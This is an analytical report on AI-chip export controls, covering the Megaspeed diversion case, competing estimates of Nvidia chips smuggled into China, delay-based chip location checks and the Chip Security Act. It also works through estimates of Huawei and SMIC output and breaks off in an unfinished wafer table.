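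Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Jensen Huang said it had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many were in the warehouses. Tens of thousands of idle chips would be odd for a business that had borrowed billions to buy them, though new servers sometimes sit unused until there is space and power for them. An outside count by serial number could establish whether all the chips are accounted for.

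The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed when Singapore detained Alice Huang, and Nvidia's top lawyer asked the officials on the case what was going on. The Justice Department then took over the case, which it had requested as part of a criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). The order of events does not prove that Nvidia's call had any influence, but Commerce's own inquiry stopped at that point. On 10 November 2026, about 18 months after investigators had asked for the sales records, Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List.

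BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November. They now need a licence for any item covered by US export rules, and BIS will presume denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not write that any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

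The listing may leave a gap for slower chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026). One possible reason is that US rules do not automatically cover foreign-made chips that fall below the 3A090 limits and never pass through the United States.

Days later, reports said a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips was at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How it got to Shanghai is unconfirmed. The rack holds only 72 chips, but investigators can trace an identified machine from owner to owner, which they cannot do with a gap in trade figures.

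### The December hearings

House members questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for about 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him publicly two days later. His personal relationship with Alice Huang came up at the Senate hearing. The relationship matters for enforcement because Nvidia was supposed to be checking Megaspeed as a customer.

In May 2025 Huang said he saw no evidence of diversion. He later said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. According to him, smuggling happens after Nvidia sells its chips to server makers, whose customers are "not my customers". He believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to anyone it thought would divert them to China, and said the company was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed.

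A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. McGuire sees "a massive compliance failure" at the company. Both could be right, since a company can check its customers badly without breaking the law. Senators asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but did not get a clear answer, despite pressing him. They also want to question the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and have authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear on 17 December.

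### Estimates of diverted chips

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early estimate of how many chips were being smuggled into China. Its researchers multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. They estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 20,000 to 800,000.

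In April 2026, Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had reached China illegally. It added up the missing or diverted chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusted that figure for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated sales on the Chinese grey market with a version of the CNAS method. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total computing capacity, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

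The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. It also depends on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which make up about 90% of the alleged total. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips count as 111,000 H100-equivalents because most were reportedly Blackwells, though Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China. If Nvidia really has found nearly all of them, the alleged total falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

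Small cases may escape notice. An older report by IAPS, a research group, describes a scenario in which many shell companies each buy a few chips from distributors. Such purchases would be hard to find in any of these sources.

The largest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The figure excludes chips Nvidia designed to comply with the export limits, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). SemiAnalysis sells the model behind the figure, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

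Some of the supporting trade data is public. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they were shipped, so servers that pass through a third country appear only in the Chinese figures. Many of these are ordinary servers, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of a server with eight AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimates the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

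These estimates use different units and periods:

| Estimate | Period | Method | Result | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Sellers times sales | 140,000 chips | 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | Known cases and grey market | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 466,000 |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25, Malaysia only | Gap in customs figures | About $3 billion | 100,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, trade data | 2026 | Customs figures and prices | At least $11 billion | 350,000 |
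| SemiAnalysis, model | To late 2026 | Production and deliveries | Over 1.5 gigawatts | 750,000 to 1.1 million |

The dollar conversions assume $31,000 per chip, roughly the price in the Super Micro case. The gigawatt conversion assumes 2 kilowatts per B200 or 1.4 per H100, including each chip's share of the power for the server and cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives a figure of up to 1.5 million chips, which would mean 1 kilowatt each, less than an H100 server uses per chip.

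The two largest estimates may not conflict. Epoch AI's 466,000 chips would draw about 0.7 gigawatts. If the $11 billion of trade in 2026 consisted entirely of Blackwell chips at normal prices, it would add another 0.7 gigawatts, bringing the total close to SemiAnalysis' figure. But some of the trade consists of ordinary servers, and smuggled servers can cost up to twice the normal price, so the money may buy only half as many chips.

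To reconcile the estimates, researchers would need to use the same cut-off date and chip mix, and know whether the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers or only the processors. A list of serial numbers would be better still. Nvidia knows which chips it sold to each server maker, and the server makers know who bought the servers. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to each data centre.

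### Checking a chip's location by delay

Inspectors would have less to do if chips could prove where they were. Satellite positioning works poorly inside data centres and is easy to fake, so engineers propose measuring delay instead. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so:

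Greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 2 milliseconds therefore means the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Passing the question on to a chip in China would only add delay.

Real cables are not straight and equipment takes time to respond, so a chip often seems further away than it is. The test can therefore show that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply does not prove that it is in China. A reply within 5 milliseconds from a server in Kuala Lumpur rules China out, because it puts the chip within 500 kilometres of the server and China is more than 1,800 kilometres away. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so even a 2-millisecond reply there would not rule China out. Using several servers narrows the area. CSET puts the accuracy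 at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device can then respond in its place. A smuggler can also keep the chip offline. A missing response is suspicious, but the chip may be broken or still in its box, so someone has to inspect it in person. The test also does not show who is using the chip, so a Megaspeed server in Malaysia would have passed while Alibaba was renting it.

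Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. It uses server data as well as communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the tool, but it gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, under 2% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it.

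### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location checking for exported advanced chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The Commerce Department would choose among several mechanisms, including inspections at the buyer's site, statements from companies and location signals from the chips. Sellers would have to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, or when someone appeared to have tampered with it.

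The committee gave Commerce much more time than the original bill had, as Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, shows:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| A security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| A rule on reporting failures and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| A study of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
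| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them suitable | Compulsory | Optional, within two years of the study |

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, objects to these deadlines. If the act became law in December 2026 on the March terms, the first mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones might not be until the end of 2030. She also criticises the wording on inspections, which must be "periodic" but need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can move equipment before the inspectors arrive.

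The mechanism Commerce chooses may matter more than the deadlines. A statement from the buyer would add little in a case like Megaspeed's, where sellers already relied on what the company said about itself. Location signals would have helped more in finding the 50,000 missing chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his claim. Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own tracking tool, so it is hard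 to argue that basic tracking is infeasible. The industry has a better argument about reliability, because nobody has yet tested such a system on millions of chips whose owners are trying to defeat it.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The House's defence bill includes the Chip Security Act along with the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The deadlines in the final law may differ from the March deadlines.

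The March version would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a register of where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman thinks it should be compulsory. With such a register, senators could have asked the department how many chips Megaspeed had, instead of relying on Huang.

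## Tracking what Chinese chipmakers can do

China's chip supply includes both smuggled chips and chips it makes itself, and outsiders have no direct count of either. Huawei, a private company, does not publish its chip sales. SMIC publishes accounts but no longer says how much of its revenue comes from each process node. Governments and analysts therefore rely on indirect evidence, most of which reaches them months late.

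### Who watches

| Body | Works for | Publishes | Keeps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | The administration | Rules, Entity List notices, testimony | Licence data, case files, most estimates |
| CIA and other intelligence agencies | The president, officials, congressional committees | A short annual threat assessment | Sources, intercepts, nearly all estimates |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department | Tests of Chinese AI models | Classified tests, company data |
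| House Select Committee on China | Congress | Reports, letters, hearings | Whistle-blowers' names, some documents |
| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Congress | An annual report, hearings, studies | Classified material it receives |
| Taiwan's Investigation Bureau and prosecutors | Taiwan's government | Raids and charges | Open inquiries |

To set a useful threshold, BIS has to judge what Chinese factories can make, but it rarely publishes that judgement. Outsiders learn more from hearings. According to Legis1, a hearing on 14 July 2026 brought the first official confirmation that Nvidia had begun shipping H200s to China. At the same hearing, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, called his enforcement unit overburdened. Rep. Young Kim (2026) noted that BIS was asking Congress to double its budget.

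The intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit people inside Chinese companies, but they publish very little of what they learn. Their public threat assessment of early 2024 spent only a sentence or two on advanced chips, saying that China was making progress at 7 nm with DUV machines but would struggle to produce good chips in volume without EUV. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) cites a December 2026 Washington Post report that the CIA had started giving leading US AI companies top-secret intelligence on China's AI work. Those companies also lobby on chip exports, and outsiders cannot check a figure that comes from a secret briefing.

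Government analysts also use public evidence. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence run a recently hacked system for analysing unclassified material. Such material can include satellite images and data bought from commercial vendors, according to Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models rather than chips. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones. Such a lag could come from a shortage of chips, weaker data or weaker training methods, so these tests provide little evidence of what Chinese chip factories can produce.

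Congress does its own monitoring through a commission and a House committee. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) appeared on 18 November with 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The commission called China's shortage of computing power considerable and attributed it mainly to US export controls, according to 吳's *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (2026). The House committee investigates individual companies and takes tips from whistle-blowers by email.

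Taiwan can get information that Washington cannot, because Chinese chipmakers recruit there. In March 2025, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was looking into 11 Chinese companies suspected of poaching engineers, and that SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa as cover. Investigators can learn from such cases which skills a chipmaker is short of, but not whether its new recruits have solved the problem.

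### The Mate 60 Pro

In a teardown, engineers remove a chip's packaging, photograph the circuits under an electron microscope and measure the spacing between transistors and wires. Foundries lay out their circuits differently, so an analyst with a library of earlier chips can usually identify the manufacturer and the process. A teardown cannot show how many chips the factory made or how many it threw away.

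Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro phone on sale on 29 August 2023. TechInsights took one apart and within a week identified its processor, the Kirin 9000S, as a 7 nm-class chip from SMIC. Huawei's best phones had previously used TSMC processors bought before the 2020 restrictions. The teardown showed that SMIC could make a complex 7 nm-class processor without EUV lithography.

An earlier sign came in July 2022, when TechInsights found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a Bitcoin mining machine, about a year after the machine went on sale. But a mining chip repeats one small circuit many times and can work with some copies broken. A phone processor combines many different circuits, so finding one was much stronger evidence of what SMIC could make.

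Two weeks after the Mate 60 Pro teardown, Raimondo told Congress that the government had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale". One phone could not disprove that, but later phones were better evidence of production at scale. Huawei used SMIC processors in several more product lines, which a factory that could make only samples could not have supplied.

A new product can also contain old parts. In December 2023 Huawei began selling a laptop with a 5 nm processor, and some commentators concluded that SMIC had advanced another generation. TechInsights took the laptop apart and found that the processor was a TSMC chip from 2020.

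Phones are useful to analysts because anyone can buy one and Huawei tends to use SMIC's newest process in phones first. A later teardown of the Mate 80 Pro Max found a chip made with SMIC's next process, N+3, according to TechInsights' *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C*. AI chips are harder to get because Huawei sells them to companies, in servers or whole racks.

### The Ascend 910C

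Huawei began shipping the 910C in large numbers early in 2025. TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had completed its first analyses of the chip and released them to subscribers. The main result became public on 3 October, when Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that several samples contained TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The memory was HBM2E, an older type, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*.

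According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped production. An old die suggested that Huawei was using up the stock it had obtained through Sophgo, whereas a newer one would have meant that Huawei still had access to TSMC.

Until then, the 910C's sales had looked like a rough measure of SMIC's production. A count of the dies Huawei needed shows that they could no longer serve as one. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. About 50,000 of the 2024 chips were also 910Cs. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so the finished chips contained about two million dies. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies that only about 75% of 910Cs survived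 packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. If the same was true of the 910B, Huawei needed about 2.7 million dies.

SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies. Huawei could therefore have made every Ascend chip of 2024 and 2025 without using any dies from SMIC. It probably did use some, and Patel and colleagues include SMIC dies in their totals. But sales figures alone cannot show how many dies SMIC made.

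The House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, went further in a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, saying it was "far from clear" that China could make the 910C at scale "or even at all" (House Select Committee on China, 2025). The teardown does not support the doubt that China could make any, because finding TSMC dies in a handful of samples does not show that other 910Cs had them. SMIC had also been making smaller 7 nm-class chips for years. The larger Ascend die would have had a lower yield, but even a low yield produces some working chips.

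### Customs, company and procurement records

China's customs administration publishes monthly imports by product, country of origin and Chinese province, usually within a few weeks. These figures can give early warning because a factory needs months to install a new machine and start production. But one product code can cover both advanced and older machines, and the data do not show which factory receives them. Patel and colleagues could therefore describe the diversion of more than $30 billion of imported equipment only as "possible".

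Imports of materials are a better sign than imports of machines that a factory is running. A machine can sit in a warehouse for years, but photoresist, the light-sensitive film used in lithography, generally expires within about a year. A steady rise in photoresist imports therefore suggests that factories are using more of it. However, those factories may be making older chips or screens, and import figures exclude photoresist bought from Chinese suppliers.

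Company accounts are more reliable, but they are published later and give less detail. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer of AI chips, reported that it made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI subtracted an estimated 7,000 small chips for other devices and concluded that Cambricon had sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip.

Cambricon's audited growth rates imply that it made about 25,000 chips in 2024 and sold about 39,000. Epoch AI assumes the 25,000 were all AI chips and the other 14,000 were small chips. But both totals cover all of Cambricon's products, so the other 14,000 may instead have been chips made in earlier years. This uncertainty hardly affects the 2025 estimate, because small chips brought in so little revenue that year.

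SMIC's accounts are less useful, because the company could expand quickly without making any more AI chips. It reported a monthly capacity of 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers at the end of September 2026 (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Advanced chips use twelve-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so this capacity equals about 498,000 twelve-inch wafers. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 12% of that total.

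Share prospectuses contain details that annual reports leave out. CXMT filed one in Shanghai in December 2025, and the chip designer Moore Threads filed one earlier that year. Prospectuses give audited sales figures and describe the company's main customers, suppliers and risks, though Chinese companies can hide sensitive names behind labels such as "Supplier A". The plans for new capacity are also meant to attract investors, so analysts should trust the past figures more than the forecasts.

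Suppliers' accounts can reveal a change at a chipmaker before the chipmaker discloses it. The Dutch company Besi makes machines that join dies directly to each other. China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter, which might mean Chinese companies were preparing to stack dies. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal.

Epoch AI uses an even weaker signal to estimate HBM smuggling. Listed companies in Taiwan report their revenue every month, and analysts suspect two of them, CoAsia and Faraday, of passing Samsung's memory to China. Epoch AI counts their above-normal revenue as sales of smuggled HBM, priced at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. Any other large order would also raise their revenue, and Epoch AI calls the result "highly speculative".

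Procurement tenders show what buyers want, often before they get it. The US-China Commission found that Chinese military units repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025, for uses including cybersecurity and nuclear simulation. It took this as a sign that Chinese chips did not meet the military's needs. That is plausible, but a laboratory may also ask for Nvidia chips because its software already runs on them. A tender does not prove that the chips were delivered, and the most sensitive purchases may never appear online.

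### Satellite images, papers and people

Satellite images can show a chip factory long before it starts production. In May 2025 the Financial Times published images of three new plants in Shenzhen that it linked to Huawei. Such images show a factory's size, how fast it is growing and sometimes its power and cooling capacity, but not which machines are inside or whether they work. Data on equipment spending helps fill in what the images leave out. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of factories bought $7.3 billion of equipment in 2024, up 27% in a year, which makes it unlikely that the new buildings were empty.

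Patents and conference papers show what engineers are trying to do. A patent application usually becomes public 18 months after filing, so it may appear before or after the product does. In 2024 journalists found a patent from SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker that works with Huawei, on making 5 nm-class chips without EUV lithography. A method can be patented even if it is unaffordable or gives a poor yield.

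Huawei used to say little about its AI chips but now publishes detailed plans, according to TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026). A company has reason to exaggerate in such plans, so the unflattering parts are often the most credible. Huawei's plans showed that the Ascend 950 would have a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C. McGuire suggested that perhaps every 910B and 910C had used dies made by TSMC, and that SMIC might be unable to replace them.

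Much of the best information still comes from people with inside knowledge. The Center for Strategic and International Studies got its count of TSMC dies and its figure for packaging yield from unnamed officials and industry sources. Such sources can reveal yields, which photographs do not show, and plans that have not yet been carried out. But readers cannot check what these sources say or know why they said it.

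Analysts also reuse one another's estimates, which can make a single estimate look like several. Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 for Huawei's 2025 output combines other analysts' estimates and relies most on SemiAnalysis for the 910C. Its closeness to SemiAnalysis' 805,000 is therefore no reason to be more confident in either figure. The original measurements are often behind a paywall. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) examines whether SMIC's capacity and yield will be enough for China to compete in AI chips, but its conclusion is available only to subscribers.

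### Testing the 200,000 estimate

The Commerce Department's best-known estimate came in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that China could make about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. At a hearing on 12 June, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler whether the figure covered all Chinese AI chips or only Huawei's, according to *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Kessler answered that Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend chips would be no more than 200,000 in 2025, as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*.

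Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 chips also covers only Huawei, so the choice of companies cannot explain the gap of 600,000. Counting dies instead of finished chips cannot explain it either. Epoch AI's total consists of about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, which together contain 1.4 million dies, so counting dies would widen the gap.

Commerce probably counted chips with SMIC dies, whatever memory they used. Epoch AI suggests that it may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, but taken literally, that would exclude nearly all Ascends, because CXMT made almost no HBM in 2025. Kessler's word "capacity" also fits a count based on SMIC dies, because stockpiled dies from Taiwan increase the number of chips Huawei can sell but not the number Chinese factories can make.

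If so, the size of the counting difference depends on how many of the 800,000 chips had SMIC dies:

| Chips with SMIC dies | Gap due to counting | Gap due to a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
| 400,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 800,000 | 0 | 600,000 |

The teardown makes the last row very unlikely. The first row would be exactly right if every 910C had TSMC dies and every 910B had SMIC dies. That would have taken about 1.6 million TSMC dies, allowing for packaging losses, and Huawei had enough. The match is partly luck, because TechInsights had also found a TSMC die in a 910B, and some 910Cs may have had SMIC dies.

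Patel and colleagues called Commerce's figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". They counted chips with TSMC dies, and a difference in which chips were counted probably explains most of the gap and could explain all of it, although they also thought SMIC could make far more than Commerce said. Commerce could settle the question by saying which chips it counted.

The 800,000 figure is also uncertain because it rests largely on a forecast from September 2025. The investment firm Bernstein expected 700,000, half of them 910Bs. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that 800,000 was double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. He also wrote that SemiAnalysis had forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but Patel and colleagues' report gives a similar number for 2026, when Huawei would have to rely on Chinese memory.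 McGuire's conclusion still holds, because he also tested a case with 800,000 chips and found that Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia.

### From a finding to a rule

The Sophgo case shows how fast BIS can act on physical evidence. The month after TechInsights found the TSMC die, BIS sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. BIS can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on one company without first writing a public rule. Sophgo's listing and the new foundry checks followed two months later.

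That case was unusually easy because the part was identifiable and the supplier reported the problem itself. A finding about a Chinese factory is harder to use. After the Mate 60 Pro teardown, BIS knew that SMIC could make 7 nm-class chips, but it still had to decide which machines mattered and whether the Netherlands and Japan would restrict them too. BIS tightened its rules on chips and equipment in October 2023, seven weeks after the phone appeared. Officials had already been working on those rules for months, so the teardown can't have been the main cause of the changes.

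The departments on the committee can add a company to the list by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A vote to add a company can be delayed even when the evidence is strong. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Commerce held up Megaspeed's listing for months even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was pressing for action. The listing went ahead only after the affair had become a public scandal.

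### Political pressure on the numbers

In December 2025, six months after Kessler's testimony, the administration approved H200 sales. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. This was at least ten times the capacity Kessler had given for 2025. Some growth was likely, and the two figures may have counted different things. But Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 includes only about 430,000 910Cs, all of which depend on foreign memory.

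Nvidia had been lobbying for the sales with a report on Huawei that The Wire China obtained. Nvidia warned that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand" because of its stockpile and SMIC's growth, and estimated that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025. Nvidia took its figures from think tanks, SemiAnalysis and investment banks, and did no modelling of its own.

Nvidia argued that its Chinese rivals could already build competitive systems, and pointed to Chinese models designed to run on local chips. Its figures were not absurd, but it left out how much slower Huawei's chips were and counted Huawei's stockpile of TSMC-made dies as a sign of strength. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, drew the opposite conclusion, asking why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many dies itself.

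Supporters of the controls can be selective too. In his letter, Moolenaar reasonably asked Commerce for the evidence behind the H200 decision. But he also said that a planned Huawei chip, the 910D, would be a step backwards, citing only an article on an investment website. McGuire helped design the controls he defends. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts and has argued for stricter enforcement.

Huawei's own statements are not neutral either. The company needs to look strong to win customers, but looking too strong could bring tighter controls. On 10 June 2025, two days before Kessler testified, Chinese state media quoted Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, as saying that the United States was exaggerating Huawei's achievements. Three months later, the company published a plan to release faster AI chips over the next three years.

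## Estimating how many AI chips China can make

A finished AI chip needs working logic dies, memory and a package that joins them. Extra dies cannot replace missing memory, so output depends on whichever part runs out first:

Finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages that factories can start)

Published estimates of Chinese output differ by millions of chips, largely because analysts start from different parts of this formula. Estimates that count only SMIC's wafers reach several million Huawei Ascends a year, and those that count memory are far lower.

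### Counting good dies

A wafer is round and dies are rectangular, so some dies at the edge are incomplete. A common approximation subtracts them:

Dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, the size used in Huawei's Ascend 950, or 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, the size used in the older 910C.

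Multiplying the number of dies on a wafer by the yield, e^(−A×D), where A is the die area and D is the defect density, gives the number of dies that work. At an assumed defect density of 0.2 per square centimetre, a wafer has 64 good dies for the 950 and 21 for the 910C. The 950 gets about three times as many because its die is 40% smaller.

Suppose SMIC gives Huawei's AI chips 20,000 wafers a month. With the smaller die, that makes about 15.5 million good dies a year, enough for 7.7 million two-die packages before packaging losses. The result depends heavily on the assumed defect density:

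| Defects per cm² | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer | Good 665 mm² dies per wafer | Two-die packages a year, 400 mm² | Two-die packages a year, 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96 | 41 | 11.5 million | 5.0 million |
| 0.2 | 64 | 21 | 7.7 million | 2.6 million |
| 0.26 | 51 | 14 | 6.1 million | 1.7 million |
| 0.5 | 19 | 3 | 2.3 million | 350,000 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 0.1 | 320,000 | 12,000 |

Nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows the true defect density. Epoch AI uses an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, which corresponds to 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that nearly 40% of Huawei's AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. For a 665-square-millimetre die, those yields correspond to 0.14 and 0.24 defects per square centimetre, respectively. But Huawei was using many TSMC dies at the time,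 so these figures may be a poor guide to SMIC's defect density.

Press reports in December 2025 put the yield of Cambricon's best chips at about 20%. That yield would mean 0.24 defects per square centimetre if Cambricon's dies are the size of the 910C's, or 0.4 if they are the size of the 950's.

These figures mostly describe SMIC's older process, N+2. SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on its newer one, N+3, which needs more patterning. Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026) reports a teardown of an N+3 phone processor. The finest wires were 32.5 nm apart, too close for the double patterning that TSMC uses on a comparable process, so SMIC apparently has to double the pattern twice. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights predicts that N+3 will have low yields on dies much larger than a phone processor's, and doubts that the process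 is viable for data-centre chips at all. Huawei nevertheless uses N+3 for its data-centre chips, though with smaller dies than before.

The yield formula is probably too pessimistic for large dies. It is based on evenly scattered defects, but real defects tend to cluster, so the same number of defects ruins fewer dies. Engineers often use Y = (1 + A×D ÷ α)^(−α) instead, where a smaller α means more clustering. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre and α at 3, about 11% of the 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with under 4% in the simple formula. Designers can also switch off a faulty group of arithmetic units and sell the rest of the die as a slightly slower chip.

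### How many wafers SMIC has

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call this estimate conservative. In September 2025 they concluded that SMIC would soon no longer be the bottleneck in Ascend production. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they also expected many of these chips to go unfinished for lack of memory.

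Their report says that 20,000 wafers a month could yield "millions of Ascend die per month". This must be a mistake for "per year", because even with no defects, 20,000 wafers would hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size. Their other claims fit the formulas better. Making a million working dies of that size a year would take about 3,900 wafers a month at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, or 6.5% of the capacity they expect in 2026.

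Other reports imply a much smaller starting point. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, SMIC wants to raise its 7 nm and 5 nm capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which means it began with about 20,000. The same article puts China's total capacity at 22 nm and below at only 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025. If that is right, most of Patel and colleagues' 45,000 cannot have existed unless nearly all of this capacity was at 7 nm.

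Capacity added in 2026 also comes too late for most of that year's chips. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with roughly three months for similar processes at TSMC. Chips finished in 2026 therefore come from wafers started between about May 2025 and April 2026.

SMIC's advanced lines also make processors for the tens of millions of phones Huawei sells each year. The table below shows the wafers Huawei would need each month to make the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI estimates for 2026, plus an assumed 40 million phone processors. It uses Epoch AI's assumption of an 80% packaging yield for the Ascends.

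| Defects per cm² | 1.07 million Ascend 950s | 430,000 Ascend 910Cs | 40 million phone processors | Total wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
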